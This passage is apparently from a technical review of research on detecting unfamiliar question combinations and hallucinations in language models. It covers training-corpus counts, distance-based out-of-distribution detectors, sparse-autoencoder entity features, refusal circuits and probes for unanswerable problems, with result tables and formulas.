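One test question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare in the corpus, so the system retrieves passages at the start, and the model correctly names the director as Xawery Żuławski. It then gives his mother's name as "Anna Żuławski". Those two names never occur together in the corpus, so the system searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother", and the model corrects its answer to Małgorzata Braunek. A competing system that relied on the model's uncertainty failed to detect that the model had made up a director's name, because the model was confident about it.

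Min and colleagues tested the system on two sets of questions that require several facts. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA: no lookup | Best other method | QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA: no lookup | Best other method | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 24.4 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
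| OLMo-2 32B | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 | 22.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.5 | 33.5 | 38.4 | 20.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.4 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 21.6 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1 | 51.0 | 59.7 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

On OLMo-2, the system beat the best other method by 5 to 12 points. The developers of the last four models haven't disclosed their training data, so the researchers substituted the OLMo-2 corpus and still gained 3 to 14 points. They think the substitution works because large web corpora overlap so much. The pair count seems to matter more than the name count. For the 7-billion-parameter model on 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy fell by 5.1 points without the pair count and by 2.5 without the name count.

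All of these gains come from looking things up at the right moment. Min and colleagues suggest that a model could also decline to answer when the counts are low, but they didn't test this.

### What the counts miss

To find out which errors the pair count misses, the researchers had GPT-5.2 mark the false sentences in 200 wrong answers from each dataset. The system had flagged 95 of the 183 false sentences from HotpotQA (52%) and 95 of the 202 from 2WikiMultihopQA (47%). In about 60% to 70% of the missed cases, the two names occurred together in the corpus, but the sentence gave the wrong relation between them. For example, Jane Austen and Charlotte Brontë appear together on many pages, so a claim that they were sisters would not be flagged.

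An optional check searches for the whole claim as a phrase and triggers a lookup if the phrase never occurs. It raised the share of false sentences caught to 81% and 77% and improved accuracy by about two points, but it increased the number of lookups by 39–51%.

These figures don't show how often a zero count marks an error. The researchers examined only wrong answers, so they didn't count true sentences whose names never occur together. Such sentences exist, partly because the search needs an exact match and treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different names. When the detector flags one of these true sentences, an unnecessary lookup takes little time, but abstaining would deprive the user of a correct answer.

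The system also counts pairs in the model's answer, not in the user's question. Suppose a user asks whether the writer of *Pride and Prejudice* was still alive when the Eiffel Tower opened. The model might write that Austen wrote the novel, that she died in 1817 and that the tower opened in 1889. Each of these pairs is common in web text, so the system wouldn't intervene, even if nobody had asked the question before. Not intervening would be correct, but the system wouldn't have detected that the combination was new.

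Only the conclusion would connect Austen to the tower, and the extractor is meant to skip conclusions. Its training examples include sentences beginning with "Thus" or "Therefore", for which the correct output is an empty list. If the model got all three facts right but still concluded that Austen was alive in 1889, the system would probably miss the error, because it checks the individual facts but mostly doesn't check the inference drawn from them.

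The name count measures how unfamiliar a topic is. Because it is an average, it can be high even when one name is rare. For example, if one name occurs two million times and another never occurs, the average is one million. But when Min and colleagues used the count for the rarest name instead of the average, accuracy changed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

### Comparing whole phrases and meanings

A more direct approach is to look up the wording of the question itself. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, did this for RedPajama-INCITE, a model with a public training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. They looked up every run of one to five tokens in a question. One of their scores compares the count of each run of $n$ tokens, $g_t^{\,n}$, with the count of its first $n-1$ tokens, $g_t^{\,n-1}$:

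$$S=\frac{1}{T-n+1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n+1}\log\frac{\mathrm{Count}(g_t^{\,n})+\epsilon}{\mathrm{Count}(g_t^{\,n-1})+\epsilon}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the question, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The score is low when familiar words occur in an order that is rare in the corpus, so low scores should identify some new combinations.

Training-data counts for the question were a weak predictor of errors. On general-knowledge questions, they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. They didn't help at all when the answer was in a passage supplied with the question. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor.

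The researchers then trained classifiers to predict errors from the answer's probability, with or without corpus counts. With counts, the best classifier's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.1% on one set of general-knowledge questions and from 71.2% to 72.8% on the questions with passages. On a second general-knowledge set it rose from 64% to 73%, though results there varied a lot between runs. The classifiers given counts also received the question's probability, so the counts may not account for the whole gain.

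Sequences of five tokens tended to work worse than sequences of three or four, because the exact five-token sequence was often missing from the corpus, which made many ordinary questions look new.

Exact matching also makes a paraphrase look new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, avoid this by comparing meanings. An embedding model $\phi$ turns each text into a vector, and the novelty of a text $y$ is its distance from the closest document $d$ in the training corpus $\mathcal{C}$:

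$$\min_{d\in\mathcal{C}}\big(1-\cos(\phi(y),\phi(d))\big).$$

They applied this to the outputs of two small open model families, not to users' questions. They point out that nonsense would score as highly novel, because nothing in the corpus resembles it. So when they compared novelty across tasks such as mathematics, they included only outputs that passed a correctness test.

A detector that uses only the closest document may also classify a question as familiar when that document covers only one of the question's two subjects. The question about Austen and the Eiffel Tower, for example, might lie close to a biography of Austen that never mentions the tower.

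### Likelihood and distance

Statistical detectors summarize the training inputs once and then measure how well each new input fits the summary, so they don't need to search the corpus for each question. The simplest version estimates the probability $p(x)$ of an input and flags the input if $p(x)$ falls below a threshold.

A high probability doesn't guarantee that an input is typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a normal run contains about ten tails, and a run without any would be suspicious. Detectors that estimate the probability of images or text can likewise score strange inputs as more probable than ordinary ones.

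Another common method measures distance. It represents each training input as a vector, calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together), and gives a new input $z$ the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$d^2(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Take two features, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One could be how medical a text is, and the other how technical its vocabulary is. If their correlation in the training data is $\rho$, the formula becomes

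$$d^2=\frac{x_1^2-2\rho x_1x_2+x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Now compare a text at (1.5, 1.5), which is medical and technical, with one at (1.5, −1.5), which is just as medical but written in very plain words. Each value taken alone is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so neither text looks unusual feature by feature. The distance depends on the correlation:

| Correlation in training | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |
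|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 / 0.19 ≈ 2.4 | 8.55 / 0.19 = 45 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the plain medical text stands out. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 31% of training texts lie at least as far out as the first text, but only about one in six billion lie at least as far out as the plain medical text. If the features were independent in training, both texts would score 4.5, and the detector couldn't identify the plain medical text as unlike any in the training data.

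A Mahalanobis detector can detect a new combination if it breaks a strong correlation between features. It can't detect a new combination of three features if every pair of them is familiar. Suppose three features are each +1 or −1, and in training the third always equals the product of the other two. Only four of the eight possible combinations then occur. If those four are equally common, no two features are correlated, and all eight combinations have a squared distance of 3, so the detector can't distinguish the four that never occurred from the four that did.

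### Detectors tested on changes of topic and style

For text, the vector $z$ is usually the average of the token vectors. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging can hide the differences that make a text unusual. In its toy example, every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every unusual text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so Mahalanobis distance can't separate them.

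AP-OOD replaces the equal average with several weighted ones. For each of a number of learned directions $w_j$, it gives more weight to tokens $z_s$ that point in that direction:

$$\bar z_j=\sum_s a_s z_s,\qquad a_s=\frac{\exp(\beta\, w_j^{\top}z_s)}{\sum_{s'}\exp(\beta\, w_j^{\top}z_{s'})}.$$

It does the same for the whole training corpus to get a reference vector $\mu_j$, then adds up the squared differences along all the directions:

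$$d^2=\sum_j\big(w_j^{\top}\bar z_j-w_j^{\top}\mu_j\big)^2.$$

In the toy example, with direction $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$, the tokens of a familiar text score 2 and −2. The first token gets 98% of the weight, so the weighted average is about 1.9. Both tokens of an unusual text score 0, so their weighted average is 0, and the two kinds of text are now easy to separate. When $\beta$ is zero, all tokens get equal weight, and the method can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance if it uses as many directions as features.

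In the toy example, each coordinate takes a familiar value and only the pairing is new, which makes it a simple case of compositional novelty. The real tests instead used a model trained to summarize BBC news articles and measured whether the detectors could distinguish these from other news articles, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. The table gives AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100. Perplexity is based on the probability the model assigns to its own summary, while the other two methods examine the input.

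| Unfamiliar source | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 41.7 | 69.0 | 97.5 |
| Articles from other newsrooms | 52.9 | 86.4 | 98.5 |
| Reddit posts | 82.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Chat dialogues | 77.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The older methods easily detected a change from news to dialogue but struggled with a change from one news publisher to another. AP-OOD did well on both. The shift was much harder to detect in English–French translation. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, AP-OOD accepted 70% of the unusual ones, compared with 77% for the best earlier method.

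In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) use distance to detect harmful prompts without training on any. They collected about 40,000 safe instructions and represented each one with three embedding models. They drew a neighbourhood around every safe prompt, just large enough to contain the safe prompts nearest to it. For a new prompt, they check whether it falls inside any of these neighbourhoods and how many contain it. They also draw a neighbourhood around the new prompt and check whether it contains any safe prompts and what share of them it contains. This gives twelve numbers per prompt, four from each embedding model. They then use a statistical model, fitted only to safe prompts, to check whether the numbers are typical.

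The tests covered toxic comments, hate speech and attempts to trick models into giving harmful answers. With a threshold that caught 95% of one set of offensive social-media posts, the method wrongly flagged 2% of safe prompts, compared with 75% for the best competing method. But the safe prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant, so they differed from the posts in style and source as well as in harmfulness. The result shows that the method can detect a very different kind of text, but not whether it would flag a polite, ordinary question that joins two familiar subjects in a new way.

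### Detectors tested on new combinations

The clearest test of this kind uses images. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures of familiar objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle on the inside. Most of the more than a dozen existing detectors they tested had an AUROC between 50 and 60. The same detectors mostly scored above 80 in the usual test, where the unfamiliar images show different subjects.

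The researchers' own detector locates the parts of an object, matches them to the parts in familiar images of the same class, and measures how well their positions and appearance agree. It scored 94.2 on the impossible objects. A simpler version that neither locates the parts nor compares their arrangement scored 81.1, so comparing the arrangement can't account for the whole improvement. On real photographs of object classes with similar parts in different arrangements, the full detector scored 75.4, compared with 70.0 for the best existing one.

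For language, the direct tests come from semantic parsing, the task of translating sentences into formal queries or commands. Most of them measure a model's uncertainty rather than the input's distance from the training data. Besides transformers, Lukovnikov and colleagues tested an older recurrent architecture, which processes words one at a time. On SCAN's long sequences, the recurrent model detected new inputs with an AUROC of 93.6, compared with the transformer's 79.8. The transformer did better on the "jump" commands. Averaging the predictions of three models of each type gave an AUROC of at least 96 on every SCAN and CFQ test, so each architecture detects some new combinations that the other misses.

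They also checked whether the transformer had simply learned that "jump" never occurs at certain positions in a sentence. When they added training examples with "jump" in all of those positions, detection got slightly worse but remained very good.

Those results are for detecting novelty. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, measured what happens when a system abstains because of its uncertainty. Their models translate questions into SQL, a database language. For the models they fine-tuned, the uncertainty of a query is that of its least certain token:

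$$u=\max_l H(p_l),\qquad H(p_l)=-\sum_v p_{l,v}\log p_{l,v}.$$

Here $p_{l,v}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $l$. A small classifier, fitted on part of the test data, decides from $u$ whether to withhold the query. These are the results for a fully fine-tuned Llama 3 8B:

| What is new in the test | Correct queries before abstaining | Errors caught | Correct queries still returned |
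|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 73% | 76% | 28% |
| Combinations of known SQL elements | 70% | 91% | 17% |
| Longer queries | 36% | 88% | 2% |
| Some questions have no answer in the database | 64% | 69% | 51% |

The first and last columns are shares of all questions. On new combinations, the system caught nine in ten errors but also withheld three-quarters of the correct queries. On longer queries, it withheld nearly all of the correct ones. The paper defines the rate of wrongly withheld queries in two ways, and these percentages use the definition from its results table.

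On the dataset with unanswerable questions, which had no large shift in combinations, the system withheld only about a fifth of its correct queries. Somov and Tutubalina also found that uncertainty was better at detecting unanswerable questions than at detecting wrong queries.

Some of these "new" combinations may have appeared in the models' pretraining data, which *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) calls "combination leakage". If so, the downside of abstaining on combinations that really were new could be different.

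Other studies of semantic parsing suggest that how useful a model's uncertainty is depends on the setting. *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) reports that uncertainty still helps to detect errors on unfamiliar data when the model translates sentences into graphs. In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) found that calibration varied across models and datasets.

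### Predicting which new combinations will fail

Comparison with training data can also be used to study which new combinations a model gets wrong. *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (Bogin, Gupta and Berant, 2022) does this with tests in which no test program (the formal version of a sentence) had occurred in training.

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models. All four agreed on whether an example was easy or hard in 75% to 87% of cases, far more often than by chance. Difficulty therefore depends largely on the example and the training data, and less on the choice of model.

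To predict it, they break each program into small connected pieces, such as a function together with one of its arguments. They look for the most similar piece in the training programs, and the piece with the worst match determines how easy the program $p$ should be:

$$\hat e(p)=\min_{s\in S(p)}\ \max_{s'\in S_{train}}\mathrm{sim}(s,s').$$

Here $S(p)$ is the set of pieces in the new program and $S_{train}$ is the set of pieces in training. Two pieces are similar if they differ in only one symbol and the two symbols occur in similar surroundings. For example, suppose "exists" and "most" both occur under "and" and "or", and share one of the two functions beneath them. They match 100% on what is above them and 50% on what is below, so their similarity is 75%. This similarity measure resembles the coverage principle, in which a learner can swap fragments that behave alike, but the measure compares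 the surroundings of symbols instead of their results.

On five datasets, the best versions of this rule separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 78 to 93. Program length did no better than chance. Treating every unseen piece as equally difficult, instead of accounting for similarity, lowered the score from 93 to 85 on one dataset but made little difference on the others.

The rule needs the correct program for each test question, but a system in use has only the program its model produced. If the model misread the question and wrote a familiar but wrong program, the rule would rate the question as easy. The rule also requires the full set of training programs, which was feasible for these small datasets but would be much harder for a general-purpose model's training data.

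### Distance and the chance of error

Distance can even fail to measure novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance of its internal features separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.54. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly. In larger models, even a probe trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images couldn't fully separate the harder cases.

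They also criticize detectors based on uncertainty, because a model can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous input and confident about an unfamiliar one. This is a serious fault in a novelty detector, but a less serious one in a system that decides when to abstain.

Even a perfect novelty detector wouldn't be enough to decide when a model should abstain. It would flag every test program in Bogin and colleagues' experiment, but the smaller version of Google's T5 model got 88% of these new programs right on one dataset of artificial sentences and 24% right on a dataset of questions in people's own words. Abstaining on every new program would therefore withhold mostly correct answers on the first dataset and mostly wrong ones on the second.

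A query's distance from the training data also stays the same when a model gets more time to reason, even if the model's accuracy rises. To use distance to decide when a model should abstain, a developer would have to measure that model's error rate at each distance, and measure it again whenever the prompt or the amount of reasoning changed.

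## Signals inside the model

A model answering a question has no index or statistical summary of its training data to compare the question with, but its activations may still differ between familiar and unfamiliar material. Chang and colleagues found that activations in small models clustered more tightly when more evidence supported a combination. In finished models, most of the research evidence is about names.

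### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognizes a name. An activation vector mixes many kinds of information, and its individual entries rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a large dictionary:

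$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j.$$

Each direction is called a feature, $a_j(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for every active feature,

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,\|a(x)\|_0,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\|a(x)\|_0$ is the number of active features. Most features are therefore inactive for any given input, and those that remain often correspond to something recognizable in the text.

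The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then measured how often each feature was active at the last token of a known name ($f_j^{known}$) and of an unknown one ($f_j^{unknown}$). The difference is the feature's separation score:

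$$s_j^{unknown}=f_j^{unknown}-f_j^{known}.$$

For example, a feature that is active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.7 for players. To find features that work for all four kinds of name, the researchers chose those with the highest minimum score across the four. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Yellow Submarine" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men".

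The second feature responds because "turquoise" and "submarine" together don't form a title the model recognizes. Both are ordinary words, so the feature can't be responding to an unfamiliar word. Within a name, then, the signal depends on the combination. But the labels are based on what the model could recall, so a real song that appeared in training would also count as unknown if the model learned no usable facts about it.

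To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations while the model was answering:

$$x^{new}=x+\alpha\,d_j.$$

On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline to answer almost every time. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer after the researchers added the known-name feature. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write in the unknown-name direction. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

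These strong interventions added a vector about twice as long as the original activations. They show that the features can cause or prevent a refusal, but not how much they contribute under normal conditions. The unknown-name feature weakens the attention that normally carries facts about the name to the place where the model produces its answer, which seems to explain part of the effect.

### Declining unless a name is familiar

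Circuit tracing, which follows how features activate or suppress one another on the way to an answer, suggests how one chat model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses such features. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Itai and colleagues describe this as a default refusal circuit.

For example, when a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppresses the default, and the model apologizes that it has no record of him. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, the features for his name suppress the default, and the model answers "Basketball". When researchers artificially activated the known-name features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. But activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about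 Jordan, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

The circuit can also fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. The known-name features were active for Karpathy, though less so than for Jordan. When researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became active and the model declined. The model had apparently answered because the name was familiar, even though it couldn't recall a paper.

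This is only one example, and it isn't strictly a case of compositional novelty, because Karpathy's papers are all over the web. But it shows what can go wrong when a model checks the parts of a question separately. Suppose a system measures the unfamiliarity $u$ of a name $n$ and of a request $r$, and declines if either is too high:

$$\text{decline if}\quad \max\{u(n),\,u(r)\}>\tau.$$

Karpathy is a familiar name and asking for a paper is a familiar request, so both scores are low and the system answers. It would answer even if the model had never learned about any of his papers.

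Ferrando and colleagues' features are also limited by where they are measured. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at a name can't depend on anything that comes later. The questions "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player LeBron James knighted?" therefore produce identical activations at "James". The first has a well-known answer and the second has none, but no signal measured at the name can distinguish them. A signal that depends on the whole question has to be measured after the model has read every relevant word.

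### Familiar names and unreliable facts

Familiarity with a name is also a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) suggests that a model learns a fact only if texts mention that fact often enough, however famous its subject. The paper gives the example of a famous bridge whose name appears in thousands of texts, only a few of which mention the year it opened. Models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about founding years, compared with under 1% of questions about capitals.

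In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and accuracy for the same names. Brzezinka asked four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, to say in one sentence who or what something was. The names were of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. A probe separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every model. Simple measures that required no training, based on how concentrated the activity was in a few neurons, reached 0.95 to 1.00.

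The models' answers were much less reliable. Each model answered five times about each of the 42 famous athletes, and another language model graded the answers by a strict and a more lenient standard:

| Model size (parameters) | Athletes answered correctly, strict | Athletes answered correctly, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
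| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict standard counted some answers as wrong only because they hit the length limit, so the lenient figures may be fairer. Under either standard, the smallest model could say little about famous athletes without making a mistake, even though its activations almost perfectly distinguished them from invented ones. A system that answered whenever the name was familiar would have allowed most of those mistakes.

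The measures also separated famous names from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, so the signal seems to reflect how familiar a name is, not whether it is real. The signal had almost no effect on how the models answered. In 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 of them about obscure or invented ones, the models declined only twice and hedged once.

It was much harder to predict which answers about famous athletes were wrong. A probe on the largest model did best, with an AUROC of 0.93, but results varied so much across models and grading standards that Brzezinka considers this suggestive at most. Sampling several answers and measuring how much they differed in meaning reached an AUROC of up to 0.87, below the best probe but above the concentration measures.

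Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied why such errors are hard to detect. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished statements of fact, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Completing this with "Chicago" is wrong, but the error comes from Obama's real association with the city. If the statement is about someone the model has hardly encountered, the model may just name a plausible city.

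To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject and measured how much its predictions changed. If they changed more than the average for correct answers, the researchers called the error "associated", and otherwise "unassociated". They then tested how well several signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC figures for Llama:

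| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five signals detected unassociated errors well, but the last two did no better than chance on associated ones. The probe at the last token, which could use the whole statement, was only slightly better than the probe at the subject. The researchers conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether the answer is true.

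Some of this contrast follows from how they sorted the errors. Associated errors are by definition those in which the subject strongly influences the answer, so we would expect them to resemble correct recall in a probe that measures attention. That doesn't directly explain why the answer's probability and the subject's popularity also failed.

The problem is greater for popular subjects. Associated errors made up only 1% of Llama's answers about the least popular subjects, but 14% of its answers and 29% of its errors about the most popular. Training Llama to decline questions also worked less well for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues found that it declined 82% of held-out questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones, even when they trained it on questions of the same kind.

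This is probably the closest evidence on what happens when the parts of a question are familiar but the model can't supply the fact that connects them. But the researchers didn't check which facts appeared in the training data. Obama's birthplace certainly did, so some of these errors involve facts from its training data that the model failed to recall.

### Relations that produce an answer for any subject

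Models decline some questions about unknown things much more readily than others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* that this depends partly on the relation in the question, such as "is in the country of" or "is the CEO of". For some relations, a single simple formula converts a model's representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. Such a formula gives a result for any subject, even one that doesn't exist.

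Let $s$ be the vector for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and $o$ the vector for the correct answer, France. For each relation $r$, the researchers fitted an affine map, which multiplies the subject vector by a matrix $W_r$ and adds a constant vector $b_r$:

$$\hat{o}=W_r\,s+b_r.$$

They fitted it to three-quarters of a set of real facts, with a penalty on large entries in the matrix, and tested it on the rest. Their linearity score measures how much closer the map's output is to the direction of the correct answer than the subject vector was to begin with:

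$$\Delta\cos=\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat{o},o)-\cos(s,o)\big].$$

If the cosine similarity with the answer is 0.1 for the subject vector and 0.9 for the map's output, the score is 0.8.

The researchers then wrote SyntHal, a benchmark with 15 relations and 200 invented subjects for each, so the correct response is always to decline. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that each made up answers more often for more linear relations. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the rate of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. For one highly linear relation (0.94), a model placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States. The relation between a company and its CEO was less linear (0.62).

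Linearity accounts for about a third of the variation between relations in the model with the weakest correlation (0.58) and about 70% in the model with the strongest. But each correlation comes from only 15 points, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the weakest is wide, from 0.1 to 0.84. The correlation was also positive in larger models, at 0.90 for one with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 for one with 123 billion.

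The evidence is correlational, and linear relations also differ from others in other ways, such as how many answers are possible. There are only 88 constellations and about 200 countries, so a model can easily find a plausible guess, whereas a company's CEO could have almost any name. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still had some predictive value after they accounted for how concentrated the possible answers were, but they couldn't fully separate the two explanations. To test the mechanism directly, they would have to change the model's internal representations and check whether it invents fewer answers.

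SyntHal also tests unfamiliar subjects in familiar relations, so it measures the response to topic unfamiliarity. A relation's linearity score is the same for every subject, so it can't show whether a model has seen a particular pairing. High linearity would also be a poor reason to abstain, because on real subjects, the answers models gave were more accurate for more linear relations. A system that declined more of those questions would withhold some of its most reliable answers.

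The hypothesis suggests that if a relation is linear, the map could produce a plausible answer even when the model knows the subject but never learned the requested fact. The familiar name would not prompt the model to decline. Results on real facts are consistent with this. When models gave wrong answers about real subjects, their answers for more linear relations were more often real things of the right kind, such as an actual country (correlations between 0.75 and 0.82).

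### Signals that models don't act on

A model can also have a useful internal signal that its answers don't reflect. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) start from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers say as much as is useful but only what they have grounds for. For example, someone who isn't sure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can say "in Australia" instead of guessing a town. The researchers tested whether models similarly give a less specific answer when they don't recognize a name.

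One study used the Pythia models, which were trained only on a public text collection called the Pile, so the researchers could check how often a name occurred in the training text. They took facts about people, companies and products and replaced the real names with invented ones of a similar style. In samples of each type of relation, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median invented name appeared at most twice. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. A second probe, applied just before the answer, predicted whether the model was about to give a specific answer or a general one.

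The models nearly always gave specific answers anyway. The larger models even assigned a higher probability to a wrong specific answer than to a correct general one. Only small models assigned a higher probability to the general answer. Adding context about the person strengthened the preference for specific answers, including for invented people.

Pythia models, however, are trained only to continue text, not to admit ignorance. A biography that begins "Allan Peiper was born in" almost always continues with a place name, so a specific guess is a good prediction of the next words. The result shows that a familiarity signal can exist without affecting the answer, but this may not apply to chat models that have learned to decline. The signal again concerns the name, and Srinivas and colleagues didn't test known people with facts that were missing from the Pile.

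Reasoning models provide a better test of whether a model can detect a problem in the question as a whole. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models math problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact or adding an unrealistic condition. One problem was to find the value of $(1\otimes2)\otimes3-1\otimes(2\otimes3)$ without a definition of the operation $\otimes$. The researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked the necessary information, and the models did so on 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise, they invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

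The researchers trained probes on the models' activations during reasoning to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning on problems where the model had failed to abstain. When they asked for an immediate answer, the model often said it didn't know, and when they asked why the problem was unanswerable, it often gave the correct reason.

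The last result is weaker than it looks, because asking the model why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is unanswerable. The probes may also partly reflect what the model has already written. In one example, the model wrote several times that the problem might lack information but kept trying to solve it, so a probe that reads activations after one of those statements could be detecting the statement itself.

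Liu and colleagues then used the probe to monitor the reasoning and encouraged the model to abstain when the probe indicated that the problem was unanswerable. This greatly increased abstention and had little effect on problems that had an answer:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems, before | After | Answerable problems solved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
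| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

The models therefore had usable information that they weren't using. This signal also differs from the ones measured at names. The problems use mostly familiar words and operations, and whether one is unanswerable usually depends on how its parts fit together or what is missing. But the probes distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, and a new problem can be either. Such a probe could correctly classify a solvable new combination as answerable, but it wouldn't detect that the combination was new.

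### How directions for abstention differ

Itai and colleagues compared three reasons to abstain: ambiguous questions, questions about invented things, and harmful requests. For each reason, they took 64 pairs of queries that differed in one place and subtracted the average activations for the answerable queries from the average for those that called for abstention:

$$r=\bar{x}^{+}-\bar{x}^{-}.$$

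The researchers scaled the result to length one, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations of Qwen3-4B while the model answered 128 other pairs. In some of the middle layers, adding a direction increased abstention on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things, and subtracting one reduced abstention for all three reasons. But adding a direction also increased abstention on questions the model should have answered. The directions therefore control how readily the model declines to answer, but steering with them doesn't by itself make the model better at choosing when to decline.

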